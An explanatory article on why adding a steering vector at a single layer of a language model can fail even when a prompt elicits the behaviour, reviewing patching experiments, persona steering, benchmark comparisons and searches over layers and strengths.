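# Why steering a language model at one layer can fail when the behaviour is present in the model

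## What does it mean for a behaviour to be in the model but not at a layer?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, called activations, without changing its weights or prompt. Usually, an experimenter picks one layer, often near the middle of the model, and adds a fixed vector to the activations there. Prompting has the same aim but uses an instruction in the input, such as "answer as a doctor".

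An instruction to act as a doctor can work when a steering vector for the same persona fails. With the instruction in the prompt, the model discusses symptoms, asks about medication and recommends an examination. With the vector added at a middle layer and no instruction, its replies don't change. The prompted replies show that the model has the persona, even though the vector failed to produce it. The persona may be absent from the layer where the vector was added, but "absent from the layer" can mean several things, and a failed steering test provides much less evidence about most of them than it seems to.

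Most published evidence on this question comes from open-weight models with about 1 to 10 billion parameters, whose internal values any researcher can inspect and change.

### From prompt to output

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Inside the model, each token position starts with a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers that depends on the token there.

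These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer is one block of the model, and it consists of two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. The layers run in sequence. Qwen3.5-9B, the model in *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a study of linked behaviours in language models, has 32 of them. In a survey of methods for locating and changing what goes on inside such models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the work of one layer as two additions (they leave out some rescaling steps for clarity):

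m = x + attention(x)

x_next = m + feedforward(m)

Here x is the residual stream, a vector at each token position. Each layer adds its output to this vector rather than replacing it, so after layer 16 the stream at a given position is the starting vector plus the outputs of layers 1 to 16. An "activation" is the value of an internal vector, here usually the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

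The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. At each layer, the model computes query, key and value vectors from the residual stream at every position. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to give each of them a weight. It then writes the weighted sum of their values into that token's residual stream. If "doctor" is the third word of the prompt, it can affect the fiftieth word of the reply only through attention, either directly or by way of the tokens in between.

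Earlier tokens do not change as the reply grows, so the software stores their keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Because the cache holds separate keys and values for every layer, the instruction is available again at each layer and for each new token of the reply.

At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last position's residual stream by an output matrix, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out. (Researchers also apply the output matrix to middle layers, to see which token the activations there already favour; they call this the logit lens.)

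### Adding a vector at one layer

Steering inserts one extra addition into this process. If h is the activation at layer ℓ and some token position, the experimenter replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the strength, is the number that multiplies it. The layers above ℓ then run as usual on the altered value. According to Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, most methods that reuse one vector across inputs either add it at a single position, such as the last token of the prompt, or add it with the same strength at every position they touch.

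The usual recipe for v is the difference of means. For the doctor persona an experimenter collects replies that the model wrote under instructions to answer as a doctor, and other replies that it wrote under instructions to answer as a layperson. The experimenter runs both sets through the model, records the activations at layer ℓ, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h in the doctor examples) − mean(h in the layperson examples)

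Features that the two sets share, such as English grammar or the presence of a question, should largely cancel, leaving the systematic differences between them. These include the persona and anything that happened to go along with it, such as longer sentences.

Papers compute the average differently. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) first uses a second language model to discard replies that are incoherent or don't match their instruction, such as a "doctor" reply with nothing medical in it. *Behavioral Couplings* averages over the tokens of each reply and then over the examples, so that long replies don't count for more than short ones. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes averaging over the reply from a variant that records only the final token of the prompt. The final prompt token gives the model's state just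 before it begins to answer, while the average reflects the persona as expressed in the reply. The two methods can give different vectors for the same persona.

The recipe is based on the idea that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving along the direction produces more of the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the behaviours for which researchers have reported such directions. Instead of taking the difference of means, some experimenters train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from activations, and use its weights as the steering vector.

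### A fact about outputs and a fact about a layer

A model-level property is a fact about inputs and outputs, namely how often the model shows a behaviour under given prompts. For example, a model might answer as a doctor in 90 out of 100 replies when given a particular instruction. Anyone can check this without looking inside the model. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) points out that an instruction changes what a model does without updating its parameters. The same weights therefore produce both the doctor's answers and the ordinary ones, and in this sense the behaviour was in the model before the instruction was given.

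One successful prompt shows that the model can produce the behaviour, but not how often it does so or where in the model the persona arises. Layer 12 might write a "doctor" signal into the residual stream, which the twenty layers above it respond to. All 32 layers might read the instruction through the cache and each contribute a little. Or some layers might supply the vocabulary and others the cautious tone. All three arrangements could produce the same text, but only in the first would steering with a single vector at layer 12 be likely to have much effect.

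Claims about a layer are harder to state because researchers use the word "represent" in more than one way. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the uses into three levels. At the most permissive level, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, much as a person's heart rate carries information about excitement. The next level requires the information to be relevant to some goal or in a format a later stage could readily use. The most demanding level requires the system to use the information, so that the state has a causal effect on what happens next.

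On the permissive reading, a behaviour that a prompt can produce is present at every layer. Layer 17 and everything above it depend only on the residual stream after layer 16. If the doctor instruction changes the model's output probabilities, the activations after layer 16 must therefore differ between the two runs at some token position. The same holds after layer 3 and after layer 30. Baker and colleagues state more generally that processing can at best preserve information about the input, and tends to lose some. So "the behaviour is not at this layer" has to be a claim about the form of the information, the positions that hold it, or what the later layers do with it, because the layer as a whole, across all its token positions, does contain the information.

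*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions for such claims. The definitions are for a model that controls a robot, but they apply to text with little change. Let ζ be the property, with ζ = 1 if the prompt asks for a doctor and ζ = 0 if it does not. A linear probe estimates ζ from the activation h at layer ℓ by computing w·h + b, where the vector w and the number b are learned from labelled examples.

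The weakest claim is that the persona is decodable at layer ℓ, meaning that a probe trained on some examples has low error on new ones from the same source. Low error shows that the activations contain a signal correlated with the persona, but that signal may not be the persona itself. For example, if every doctor prompt came with a medical question and every other prompt with a cooking question, a probe could score perfectly by detecting the topic.

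A stronger claim is that the readout stays correct when the input is changed counterfactually. The experimenter keeps the medical question and swaps "answer as a doctor" for "answer as a lawyer", or keeps the doctor persona and asks about soup instead. Without retraining, the same probe's output must change with the persona but not with the topic. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this strong decodability, and they call ordinary decodability weak. Passing the test rules out only the shortcuts that the changed inputs would expose.

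Neither claim implies that the model uses the signal. Baker and colleagues stress that a state can hold highly relevant, easily decoded information and still play no part in producing behaviour. Jacqueline Harding's account of representation in language processing, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), separately requires that the system use the information to perform the task.

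Steerability is the claim that changing the activation changes the behaviour. In the definition of Bhardwaj and colleagues, the experimenter shifts h along the probe's own direction until the probe gives the value ζ′ that belongs to a different prompt:

h′ = h + ((ζ′ − ζ) / ‖w‖²) w

Adding c·w to h raises the probe's output by c‖w‖², so setting c to (ζ′ − ζ)/‖w‖² raises it by exactly ζ′ − ζ. This is the steering formula again, with w as the vector and c as the strength. The experimenter then compares the steered model's output with its output under a real doctor prompt. The closer the two are, the more steerable the property is.

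Most steering experiments use a looser standard, under which a layer is steerable for a behaviour if adding some vector there, at some strength, changes how often the behaviour occurs.

In the looser sense of steerability, a stronger one of the three claims can hold when a weaker one does not. For example, a vector can make a model sound like a doctor merely by raising the probability of words like "patient" and "dosage", along a path that the model does not use when it follows the instruction. Layer ℓ would then be steerable even though its activations normally hold no persona signal along that direction. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that their more demanding levels do not necessarily include the less demanding ones. Claiming that a layer represents the behaviour in the full sense therefore requires showing both that its activations carry information about the behaviour when the model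 runs without intervention and that later computation uses that information.

### What a failed test refutes

Suppose an experimenter adds the doctor vector at layer 16, at every token of the reply, and finds that doctor-like answers are no more common than before. This is a null result, meaning that the intervention had no measurable effect on the behaviour. Anyone who expected an effect was making at least seven assumptions.

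1. Layer 16 carries a persona signal that later layers can use.
2. A single direction captures the signal. Medical vocabulary and a doctor's caution about diagnosis might instead lie along separate directions.
3. The vector v points along that direction, and not mainly towards something that came with it in the examples, such as length.
4. The strength is right: large enough to matter, small enough to leave the text coherent.
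5. The token positions are right. Perhaps the change belonged at the tokens of the question, from which the reply later draws keys and values.
6. The layers above 16 pass the change on to the output.
7. The scoring detects it. A judge that looks for the sentence "I am a doctor" will miss a reply that merely sounds clinical.

If all seven hold, doctor-like answers should become more frequent. They did not, so at least one of the seven is false, but the result doesn't show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in general in the early twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains his reasoning. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with beliefs about the instruments and the surroundings, so when the prediction fails, in Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one should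 be changed". Decoding has a similar problem. A linear probe tests both whether the information is present and whether it is in linear form, so if the probe fails, the information may still be present in another format.

The successful prompt showed that the model can answer as a doctor. This rules out one explanation for the failed test, that the model lacks the behaviour and layer 16 therefore has no such signal to carry. Several of the other explanations on the list have more to do with the experimenter's choices of vector, strength, positions and scoring than with the model. Robertson and colleagues observe that a test with a fixed layer and strength can make a badly chosen setting look like a weak vector.

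Layer 16 is steerable if some vector works there at some strength. Calling it unsteerable means that no vector works at any strength, but a single test tries only one vector at one strength. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a negative steering result of this sort, with one direction, one layer and a fixed magnitude, as narrow.

A null result still has some value, and blaming the set-up can become a bad habit. Two cases from astronomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as illustrations, show that keeping a theory and blaming something else can be right or wrong. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that there was an unknown planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general relativity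 later explained the anomaly.

A null result is stronger evidence against the layer when the experimenter has checked the other assumptions well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the seven assumptions independently has a 90% chance of being true, and that the test succeeds exactly when all seven are true. The chance of success is then 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so failure is slightly more likely than not. A failure raises the probability that the first assumption is false, meaning that layer 16 carries no usable signal, from 10% to only about 19%. If separate checks have brought the other six assumptions to 99% each, the same failure raises that probability from 10% to about 65%. Real assumptions are not independent (the right strength, for one, can depend on the layer), so the exact figures mean little, but the same null result can still be weak evidence against the layer in one experiment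 and fairly strong evidence in another.

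## Which experiments show a prompt working where an intervention at one layer fails?

An experiment shows this clearly when the same model, scored the same way, produces the behaviour under a prompt but not after a change at one layer. The experimenter must also have ruled out some of the more mundane explanations for a null result, such as a vector that points the wrong way. One way is activation patching, which uses no steering vector and instead copies the model's own activation from a prompted run into an unprompted one. The copy contains everything the prompt produced at that layer and token position, at its natural size, so if it has no effect, the failure cannot be due to how a vector was averaged or scaled. Another way is to keep the vector and try it at every layer, which rules out a bad choice of layer.

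### Copying an activation from a run that works

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used patching on two models that infer a task from examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B had to put present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate from English to Spanish. Their correct prompts contain ten worked examples and then a query. For translation, these are ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by another English word. Their shuffled prompts contain the same words and query but pair the words wrongly, so "dog" might come with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". They tested each model on 64 prompts that they had not used to build or tune the interventions.

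All the interventions start from the shuffled prompt and alter the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. For each prompt the experimenters fixed a target answer and an alternative from the same pool of outputs, and computed the margin between them:

M = log p(target) − log p(alternative)

An intervention works to the extent that it raises M. As a yardstick they copied the activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and at every later one. This raised M by 4.41 nats on average in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, and both models then preferred the target on all 64 prompts. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms. Gains of this size multiply the odds of the target over the alternative by about 82 and 14.)

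They then copied the activation only at the chosen layer and let the later layers run as usual. In Qwen, at layer 7 of 28, this produced 1.4% of the yardstick gain and improved the odds by about 6%. In Llama, at layer 8 of 32, the effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A steering vector did work at the same two layers. The test used function vectors, which are built from the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. To build one, an experimenter inserts each head's average output on correct prompts into a run on a shuffled prompt, selects the heads that most improve the answer, and combines their average outputs into one vector. Added once, the function vector gave 54% of the yardstick gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but it was much longer than the natural change, meaning the difference that a real change of prompt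 makes at that layer and position. The natural change had a median length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama, while the function vectors had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, which is 77 and 26 times as much. Shih and colleagues also shrank the function vectors to the natural size and tried other directions at the large size. The table gives each effect as a share of the yardstick gain.

| Change at the last prompt token | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
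|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activations at the chosen layer and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, large | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
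| Function vector for a different task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both layers are therefore steerable in the looser sense, since a vector works there, but the state that a working prompt creates at the same place does not. In Llama, strength alone does not explain the difference, because the natural change had no clear effect even when enlarged. Qwen responded to the enlarged natural change, but it responded at least as well to a vector built for another task, so this is poor evidence that layer 7 uses a past-tense signal.

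Two further tests make it less likely that the large vector creates the same state as the prompt. In one, the experimenters added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a higher one. If the layers in between had used the vector to form a task state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, across four tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, at about layer 22 or later in Qwen and layer 18 or later in Llama. In the other test, they changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the right answer. Without the vector, Qwen followed the new assignment on 93.3% of pairs, but the vector's effect did not move to the newly correct label.

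The patch used as the yardstick includes the last layer. Copying the activation there would by itself give the first token of the answer the same probabilities as under the correct prompt, regardless of the layers below. The patch could hardly fail if the prompt worked, so its success shows little more than that the prompt works. It does not show where the signal is or that many layers have to act together. The comparison of 0.014 with 1 is therefore between one early layer and a patch that copies in a nearly finished answer.

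The patch may have failed because it went in at too early a layer. The heads used to build the function vectors appear to be at layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, if the paper follows the custom of listing layer before head. The patch went in well below them, at layer 7 or 8. If those heads bring the task to the last token when the model follows a correct prompt, the last token has not yet received it at the patched layer. The information would still be at the tokens of the worked examples, which the patch left shuffled. This is an inference from how the vectors were built, and a patch at layer 18 alone would test it. Shih and colleagues conclude only that restoring this one activation is not enough. They leave open whether the task state is at another layer or position, is spread over several activations, or is built later.

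They also used one task and one layer per model, and chose each setting because steering was strong there. The experiment therefore helps explain how a successful vector works, but provides little evidence about how often a one-layer patch fails. It also doesn't suggest that one-layer interventions fail in general. In the same paper, a small edit at layer 12 redirected the next step of a puzzle in models fine-tuned to write out the puzzle's running state.

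### A persona that survives its own removal

A persona has to last for a whole reply, while a past-tense verb takes only a token or two. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested personas in small instruction-tuned models, mainly Gemma-2-2B-IT (about 2 billion parameters), using prompts of the form "As [persona], [task]". Each of the eight personas is several clauses long. One is a primary-care physician with 25 years of practice who listens carefully to symptoms. Xu paired each persona with three review tasks, such as judging a software design in which eight services share one database, for a total of 24 combinations.

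In the main test, Xu replaced the persona text with "As a thoughtful person" and tried to restore the persona by intervening inside the model. Xu compared the model's probabilities in this altered run with those under the full persona prompt, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. The comparison covered the first ten tokens of the reply that the model wrote under the full persona prompt.

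With no intervention, the median divergence was 3.05. Inserting the true layer-14 activation from the persona run at the last token of the prompt lowered it by only about 13%, to 2.64. This experiment closely resembles the one-layer patch by Shih and colleagues, but with an open-ended reply instead of a short answer. In both, inserting the right activation at the right size had little effect.

Xu also tried an activation assembled from parts:

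h_predicted = h_baseline + Δ_persona + Δ_task

Here h_baseline comes from a prompt with a neutral persona and a neutral task. Δ_persona is the change from swapping in only the persona, and Δ_task is the change from swapping in only the task. Inserting the prediction at layer 14 gave a median divergence of 2.84. Inserting predictions at several layers at once gave 2.81 for layers 10, 12 and 14, 2.82 for five layers from 10 to 18, 3.04 for seven layers from 10 to 22, and 3.01 for nine layers from 6 to 22.

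These figures are only weak evidence that more layers don't help, because every multi-layer test used the predicted activation instead of the true one, and the prediction gets worse with depth. When Xu replaced the true activation with the prediction inside a full persona prompt on Gemma, the median divergence was 0.072 at layer 10, 0.229 at layer 14 and 0.518 at layer 18. The wider sets of layers therefore inserted increasingly inaccurate values. Xu's explanation is that holding many layers fixed blocks the processing that would otherwise carry the persona onward. That may be right, but the errors in the prediction could produce the same pattern.

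In the opposite experiment, Xu kept the persona text in the prompt but subtracted the persona's contribution, Δ_persona, at layer 14 and the last prompt token. The model then wrote 80 tokens, and Xu checked them for words that belong to each persona, such as "symptom", "diagnosis" and "patient" for the physician. At least one such word appeared in 15 of the 24 outputs, compared with 16 with no intervention and 1 when the prompt contained only the task. Removing the persona signal at that layer and position therefore had little effect while the persona text remained in the prompt. Xu attributes this to later tokens attending back to the persona text.

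The same result weakens one of Xu's positive findings. When the predicted activation replaced the true one, persona words appeared in 14 of 24 outputs, which Xu takes as a sign that the simple sum preserves the persona. But the model produced about as many persona words after the subtraction. Since the persona reached the reply either way, the count would probably have been similar whatever the inserted activation contained.

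The word count is a coarse measure. A third of the outputs under the full persona prompt contained none of the listed words, so a difference of one or two outputs isn't meaningful, but the gap between 15 and 1 is too large to dismiss. A more serious problem is that Xu did not report a word count for the runs where the persona came only from an inserted activation. The figure of 2.64 means that the ten-token probabilities stayed far from those of the persona run, but it doesn't establish whether the reply had started to sound a little like a physician. Xu, the sole author, tested models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and made all of these insertions and subtractions at a single token position.

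### Searching all the layers

Shih and colleagues patched one layer in each model, and Xu's only test with a true activation used layer 14, so a defender of single-layer steering could argue that both picked the wrong layer. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), a replication presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, best answers that objection. It tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and applied each vector at every layer in the model, one at a time.

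They compared two methods on eleven word tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. One method is the function vector. The other is the task vector, which in this line of work is an activation recorded at some layer while the model reads a prompt with five worked examples. A single formula covers both:

h′ = αh + λv

With a function vector, α is 1 and the experimenter adds λv to the existing activation h. With a task vector, α is 0 and λ is 1, so v replaces h, which is a form of patching. In both cases, the model receives a query with no examples, and the experimenter measures how much of the model's five-example accuracy the vector recovers.

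Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors with the original study's settings, and again after searching over eight strengths, from 0.5 to 64, and up to eight numbers of heads, from 2 to 1,024. Readers can use the reported success rates to calculate the percentage of model-task pairs for which the best single-layer result fell short.

| Method, at its best layer | Did not exceed 50% of five-example accuracy | Did not exceed 75% | Did not exceed 90% |
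|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 53% | 63% | 80% |
| Function vector, after the search | 24% | 32% | 48% |
| Task vector | 31% | 46% | 65% |

In about a quarter of the pairs, no combination of layer, strength and number of heads recovered more than half of what five examples in the prompt achieved. These counts probably overstate how well steering works. The search covers up to 2,048 settings for a 32-layer model, and the score is the highest accuracy any of them reached on 50 test words, so some successes will be luck.

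The choice of layer still mattered. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and task vectors did much better at their best layer than on average over layers, so an experimenter who tested only one layer would often have recorded a failure where another layer worked. Strength and the choice of heads mattered too. With the original settings, 53% of pairs stayed at or below half of the five-example accuracy even at the best layer. The search cut this to 24%, so more than half of these apparent failures came from settings that the experimenter could change.

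The number of attention heads a task needs may partly explain the failures that remained. In GPT-J, a model from the original function-vector study, a vector built from 2 of the 448 heads came close to the model's best result at naming capital cities. On the same task, Mistral-7B-v0.3 did not respond until the vector combined 128 of its 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English also needed more heads than the other tasks and was among the hardest to steer. In such cases, many of the model's heads seem to contribute to the behaviour. One vector can still work, because the outputs of many heads can add up to a single direction, but a compact signal at one place is less likely.

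The replication shows that the choice of layer does not explain why two methods of making vectors failed on word puzzles with short answers. A different vector might have worked, so the failing models may still have a usable signal at some layer. Model size may also matter, because task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters that Da Silva and colleagues tested. They compared the models' architectures and found no feature that explained the differences in results.

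### Comparisons at a layer fixed in advance

Much of the wider evidence that prompts beat steering comes from benchmarks in which the experimenters choose the layer beforehand. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the best known of these, compares methods for steering and for detecting concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For steering, prompting outperformed every other existing method, and finetuning came next. On Neuronpedia's *AxBench* page, one set of features for the 9-billion-parameter model is labelled "@20", apparently for layer 20 of the model's 42.

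The benchmark bears less directly on the question than the patching experiments do, because a method that scores below prompting can still have some effect. Its rankings also depend on how the experimenters pick their vectors. Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a few directions from a large learned set, were among the methods that did poorly. Each direction is a candidate steering vector, and the experimenters have to choose which one represents the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to make that choice and came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of added parameters. They call their result a partial rebuttal. Some of the original shortfall evidently came from the choice of direction rather than the lack of a usable one.

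In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with difference-of-means vectors, always at layer 15. For each behaviour, they contrasted five prompts that encouraged it with five that discouraged it, over 20 questions. GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly the replies showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering at layer 15 | Prompting |
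|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The doctor persona was among the cases where steering did badly, scoring roughly 40 to 60 points lower than with a prompt. Bas and Novak propose that steering can shift a general disposition but cannot supply the specific knowledge a role requires. On this account, a "Marie Curie" vector changes the style of a reply without adding facts about her life.

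Steering at layer 15 scored well for personality traits, so a general fault in the model, scoring or procedure does not explain the low score for public figures. But a layer that works for extraversion may not work for Marie Curie's persona. Her persona might be easy to steer at layer 22, or no single direction at any layer might produce it. Testing more prompts or behaviours at layer 15 would not show which explanation is right. Bas and Novak acknowledge that a search over layers might give better results for the behaviours that looked unsteerable.

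Other features of the study could also have depressed the steering scores. Trait expression rose at low steering strengths and fell at higher ones, but Bas and Novak do not state which strengths they used for the category averages. Across all trials, steered replies scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones, which suggests that many of the vectors were too strong. The baseline is also uncertain, because the prompted model is given as Llama 3.1 8B in the methods section but as Llama-2-70b in a figure caption. If the caption is right, at least part of the comparison is between steering one model and prompting a larger one.

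Bas and Novak cite earlier work by Tan and colleagues (2024) that did vary the layer, also using difference-of-means vectors. By Bas and Novak's summary, many behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength, and for some the vector pushed the model the opposite way.

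## Could the layer, the strength, the vector or the scoring simply be wrong?

After building a steering vector, an experimenter still has to choose a layer ℓ and a strength α, and each steering test covers only one such pair. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so with nine strengths there are 720 pairs for each behaviour. At 100 replies per pair, testing them all means generating and scoring 72,000 replies. Few experimenters do this, so many null results could be due to a poor choice of layer or strength.

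### Searching over layers and strengths

Robertson and colleagues treat steering as an optimisation problem. They give every setting a utility U between 0 and 100 and look for the pair that maximises it:

(ℓ*, α*) = argmax U(ℓ, α)

They steered Gemma-2-2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B towards 20 concepts, including humour, hedging, sycophancy and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. The two larger models are much bigger than most in this field. In each trial, the steered model answered 100 questions, and another language model rated every reply from 0 to 100 for both the concept and coherence. The utility is the average of the two ratings.

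Steering worked across a wide range of settings for some concepts, but for others a small change from the best layer or strength made the result much worse. Robertson and colleagues ran an automatic search that used earlier results to choose each new trial. With 50 trials per run and all layers available, the search took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of the best utility found in that run, though the number varied a lot.

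To shorten the search, they looked for a sign of a good layer that they could compute before doing any steering. From a short definition of each concept, GPT-5 generated five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. Combining every pair with every question gives N = 500 contrasts. For each contrast they took the difference between the two activations at the last token of the prompt and scaled it to length 1. If u₁, …, u_N are the scaled differences at layer ℓ, the prompt-boundary alignment of that layer is their average pairwise cosine similarity:

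A(ℓ) = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ uᵢ·uⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j

The alignment A is 1 if every contrast shifts the activation in the same direction, and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. It also measures how much the differences cancel when averaged. The squared length of the mean of the uᵢ is 1/N + (1 − 1/N)A, which is close to A when N is large, so an alignment of 0.25 gives a mean about half as long as each uᵢ.

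Layers with high alignment were much more likely to respond to steering at a suitable strength, and these layers differed between concepts. When Robertson and colleagues searched only the 15 layers with the highest alignment, the average number of trials fell from 13.7 to 8.2, a 39.8% reduction. Searching fewer layers would probably be quicker whichever layers they kept, but the best utility also changed by only 0.16 points on average, so the dropped layers rarely offered anything much better. In 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, however, the restriction clearly lowered the best utility, by up to 10.8 points. This happened mainly where alignment at the end of the prompt and alignment over the reply followed different patterns across the layers. The steering vectors came from the replies because those vectors steered better.

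### When the direction changes with the question

Some concepts stayed expensive to steer even with the shorter search. Robertson and colleagues explain this partly by what they call granularity. Suppose that on a question about tax law all five pairs of instructions shift the model towards humour in one direction, while on a question about gardening all five shift it in another. The instructions agree on each question, but the direction rotates between questions, so the average over all the questions may fit none of them well. If γ(ℓ) is the average cosine similarity between differences that share a question, granularity is

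G(ℓ) = γ(ℓ) / A(ℓ)

averaged over the layers. Concepts with higher granularity took more trials (a correlation of 0.44) and had a lower best utility (−0.46). The abstract calls the second figure a Pearson correlation and the main text calls it a Spearman correlation. If it is Pearson, granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in best utility, which leaves most of it unexplained.

Granularity is also affected by things other than rotation. On Gemma 3 27B it ranged from 0.73, for making up facts, to 1.18, for constant references to books and news media. A value below 1 means that differences from the same question agreed less than differences in general. This can happen because a fifth of the comparisons between questions use the same pair of instructions, and shared wording can also produce agreement. A separate analysis of variance supports rotation more directly. The question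 accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the instructions for 16%, and the combination of the two for the remaining 42%. Concepts that depended heavily on the question in one model tended to do so in the others.

Robertson and colleagues conclude that a useful single direction often exists, and that the main obstacle is the amount of search needed to find a setting where it works. Their comparison with prompting supports this view only for concepts of low granularity, where steering matched or beat the average of the original instructions given enough search. For concepts of high granularity, steering stayed well below that average even after an extended search. Steering's best utilities are also somewhat inflated, because the search chose each best setting using the same 100 questions that were used to score it. A bad choice of layer or strength is therefore unlikely to be the whole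 explanation for concepts of high granularity.

### An owl preference that appears only in late layers

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) steered an untreated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards owls at each of its 28 layers, as part of *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a study of how a preference for owls passes from one model to the next through training data. They used 20 prompts that ask for a choice of animal and counted the replies that mentioned an owl. Without steering, none of 300 replies did.

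The residual stream's length varies with depth, so the same α can be a large push at one layer and a small one at another. Vo and colleagues therefore scaled the strength to make the added vector the same fraction of the average residual length at every layer. This fraction was 0.93 at the strongest dose in the sweep, labelled 300. To get their main vector, the teacher direction, they finetuned three copies of the model to prefer owls, subtracted the original model's residual stream from each copy's at the last token of the prompt, and averaged the differences. Steering with this vector at dose 300 had the following effect.

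| Layer steered | Share of replies that mention an owl |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | at most 0.020 at any layer |
| 21 | 0.117 |
| 22 | 0.197 |
| 23 | 0.297 |
| 24 | 0.720 |
| 25 | 0.800 |
| 26 | 0.983 |
| 27 | 0.510 |
| 28 | 0.077 |

Anyone who tested this vector only at layer 14, the middle of the model, would have recorded a null result. Only four of the 28 layers produced mentions of owls in more than half of the replies. The push at the lower layers was not too weak, because at layer 16 it shortened the replies to 86% of their usual length, close to the 81% at layer 26, without making the model mention owls. The push could still have been too strong there. The smallest push in the layer sweep was already almost half the length of the residual stream vector, so a weaker one at an early layer remains untested.

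Other vectors for the same preference gave different results. Vo and colleagues built one from the original model alone, by subtracting its mean activation on ten neutral prompts from its mean on ten prompts about owls. Below layer 21, this vector's score never exceeded 0.013 at any dose, but at layer 25 it reached 0.940 with a dose of 225. Another vector, which contrasts owls with dolphins, reached a score of 0.997 by layer 23. It also had some effect at layers 17 to 20, where owls appeared in 10% to 21% of replies at dose 150. At dose 300, only layer 17 of these still showed an effect. Testing the owl–dolphin vector at layer 19 would therefore have shown a modest effect at dose 150 and none at dose 300.

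Steering this model does not always require late layers. Vo and colleagues point out that earlier work on character traits steered the same Qwen model at layers 16 and 20. A preference that shows in a single word may be unusual, since a vector added near the output can raise the probability of "owl" without affecting much else.

### Choosing a layer without a sweep

Because sweeps take a lot of compute, several methods try to pick layers from the training examples alone. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice can matter. They steered Qwen2.5-3B towards conscientiousness at three layers at once. The probability of the conscientious answer was 51.58% with layers 21 to 23, chosen by an existing method called LayerNavigator, and 84.86% with layers 33 to 35, chosen by one version of their own method.

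LayerNavigator prefers layers where examples with and without the behaviour separate cleanly and the individual differences point the same way. TopoSteer instead measures how widely the differences are spread. It treats each example's difference as a point, after rescaling the activations so that layers are comparable, and connects all the points with the shortest possible tree. The layer with the longest tree wins. Nguyen and colleagues prove that tree length and class separation can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose the two class means stay fixed while the variation between examples grows by a factor σ. The tree length L and the separation score D then become

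L(σ) = σ L(1) and D(σ) = B / (B + σ²W)

where B measures the distance between the classes and W the variation within them. As σ grows, L rises and D falls.

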